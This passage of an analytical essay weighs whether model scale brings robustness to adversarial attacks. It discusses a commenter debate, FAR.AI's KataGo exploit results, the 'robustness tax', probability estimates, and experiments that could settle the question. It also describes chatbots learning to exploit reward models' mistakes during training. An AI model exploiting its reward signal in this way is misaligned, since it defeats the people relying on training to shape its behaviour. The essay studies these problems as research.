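The other commenter replied that nobody knew that. There was little research on how scaling affects robustness to attack, and what existed suggested that robustness improves. This commenter took the universal law to imply that models much larger than today's would be large enough to be robust, and that models might need to be that large. KataGo was tiny compared with language models, so its defeats proved little. Researchers had published a huge number of defences, and others broke almost all of them within a year or two, perhaps because no small network can be robust.

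The first commenter objected that parameter counts aren't comparable between Go programs and language models, and that the failure of small models is no evidence that large ones succeed. The commenter also pointed to plots of many image models. On natural shifts, models trained on more data scored above the usual trend, with two CLIP models scoring roughly 53% and 55% on shifted pictures against 60% and 63% on standard ones. Under attack, models trained on more data mostly scored below the trend, and adversarial training was far more effective.

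The account of the theorem gets it backwards, since the law makes size necessary under its conditions but doesn't establish that size is sufficient. The point about failed defences is stronger. We would see a long record of failed defences on small networks if robustness were out of reach for them and came easily to large ones, but we would see the same record if robustness never came with size. We therefore can't use the record to decide which is true, and each commenter was right to deny that it supported the other's case.

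The record is also slightly less bleak than the argument requires. Many of the broken defences failed because their developers had hidden the gradients and tested the defences badly, which has little to do with network size. Adversarial training has kept most of its measured robustness since 2017, on networks that are small by current standards. The claim that robustness is impossible for small networks is therefore too strong, unless it means only that they can't do it well.

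The plots are better evidence because they compare models under attack directly. Their weakness is that they mostly vary the data. The first commenter assumed that more data and a larger model have roughly similar effects. That may be a reasonable first guess, but under the universal law the two have opposite effects, and adding data without adding variety didn't help even on natural shifts. The exchange lacked results from proper attacks on large, ordinarily trained models. Schlarmann and colleagues later found that ViT-L/14's accuracy was about zero at 2/255 on every dataset. This favours the first commenter, but ViT-L/14 is small next to the models the second commenter had in mind.

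### FAR.AI's case against waiting

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published in March 2023 by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, takes up the same question. It claims that the safety community "has often assumed" that adversarial robustness will solve itself as systems become more capable and general. It doesn't name anyone who assumed this, so it is hard to tell how common the view was, though the 2022 exchange shows that at least one person took it seriously.

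KataGo surpasses people at Go but isn't hard to fool. FAR.AI's researchers, who helped find the attack on it, use this result to argue against the hope that AI systems are vulnerable to adversarial examples only because they are immature. On this view, a system that matched or surpassed people would have learned representations at least as good as ours and would be no easier to fool. The researchers picked Go because they expected its programs, which are designed to beat an opponent, to be unusually difficult to exploit.

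They also describe a "robustness tax", the ordinary accuracy that a developer gives up for a defence. DensePure, one of the best certified defences of 2022, scored 84% on clean ImageNet pictures, a score that an undefended network had reached four years earlier. Its certified accuracy fell from 77.8% to 54.6% when the perturbation budget tripled. If the tax persists, the most capable model at any time will tend to be undefended. Later results suggest the tax can shrink, since ΔCLIP comes within 2 points of plain CLIP on clean ImageNet pictures, although ΔCLIP is also the larger model.

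*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that more capable systems are often more robust and gives pretraining as an example. It also takes seriously the idea that current systems are vulnerable because they aren't very competent, and that a truly intelligent system would have few such flaws. KataGo, for instance, is known to misjudge positions that require careful counting.

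This appeal to competence is a better argument than the one at the start of this section because it doesn't depend on robustness being one property. But it works only if errors become extremely rare. In Ford and colleagues' linear model, a tenfold cut in the error rate under noise moved the nearest error only about a third farther away. A system can therefore become far more competent by ordinary standards and still have errors close enough for an attacker to find.

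FAR.AI gave subjective probabilities for when somebody will solve the problem, relative to the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning systems powerful enough to change society profoundly:

| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

"Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, so a trick that reliably wins an attacker 10% more in a trade wouldn't count as a failure. Even by that lenient standard, FAR.AI thought it 80% likely that the problem would still be unsolved when transformative AI arrived. But it also gave a 65% chance that somebody would solve it eventually, so the disagreement with optimists is largely about timing.

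### Is robustness needed in the first place?

FAR.AI worried mainly about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems. The standard example is a reward model, which learns from people's judgements. During training, a chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

One critic replied that in this kind of training, the reward model only has to be right about the answers the chatbot currently produces, not withstand every attack. When the chatbot finds an answer that the reward model scores too highly, people mark it down and the reward model learns from the correction. On this view, a less robust reward model just needs more corrections. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to learn a task, so scale would help even if it didn't make anything robust in the worst case.

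A defender of FAR.AI's position accepted much of this but questioned how many corrections would be needed. The number might stay manageable if the reward model generalises well from each correction. If people had to correct most of the exploits one by one, the number could grow exponentially, and there would be little point in having a reward model. The process also resembles adversarial training, which has reduced vulnerability without removing it. The defender expected the trouble to come when developers train models to do things that no person can do, because training would then take longer and human corrections would be scarcer.

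The critic's point is a good one, and it changes what we should require of scale. A training algorithm that takes a limited number of steps, with people checking its results, is a much weaker adversary than someone who can search indefinitely. Tamber and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since adversarially trained reward models produced chatbots that a judge preferred only slightly more often. But the critic's point doesn't help with outside attackers, who don't submit their successful attacks for correction.

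### What would support each side

Researchers can test whether scale alone is enough for robustness to attack by training models that differ only in size, without adversarial training, and measuring the smallest change that fools each one under an attack adapted to it. If scale is enough, that change should keep growing with model size until it reaches a budget that matters. Robust accuracy at 8/255 can't show this growth because it is close to zero for every ordinarily trained model.

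Results for four of OpenAI's five CLIP ResNets come close to such a test. The largest of the four used about 16 times as much compute as the smallest, and the median smallest change DeepFool needed to fool the model rose from 0.0002 to 0.0005. An attack budget of 4/255, or 0.0157, is about 31 times larger than that. If the trend continued unchanged, the median would reach this budget at roughly 34,000 times the compute of the largest of the four, and an attacker would still defeat half the pictures. This estimate is very rough, because rounding in the two medians alone would allow anything from about 1,000 to 20 million times, and part of the increase probably reflects the larger models' better ordinary accuracy. A careful repetition with bigger models could provide real evidence that scale alone brings robustness if the trend were steeper, but a flat trend would count heavily against that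 claim.

The more modest hope, that scale makes adversarial training good enough, already has support for attacks limited to a fixed amount of pixel change. The case would be much stronger if large adversarially trained models also resisted kinds of attack not used in their training, such as writing on the picture. It would weaken if accuracy on attacked pictures stalled well below human accuracy on the same pictures, despite larger networks and better data.

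For reward models, the useful measurement is how many human corrections it takes to keep a chatbot's training on course as the chatbot grows. The critic expects that number to stay manageable or fall, while FAR.AI's defender expects it to rise once chatbots outperform the people correcting them.
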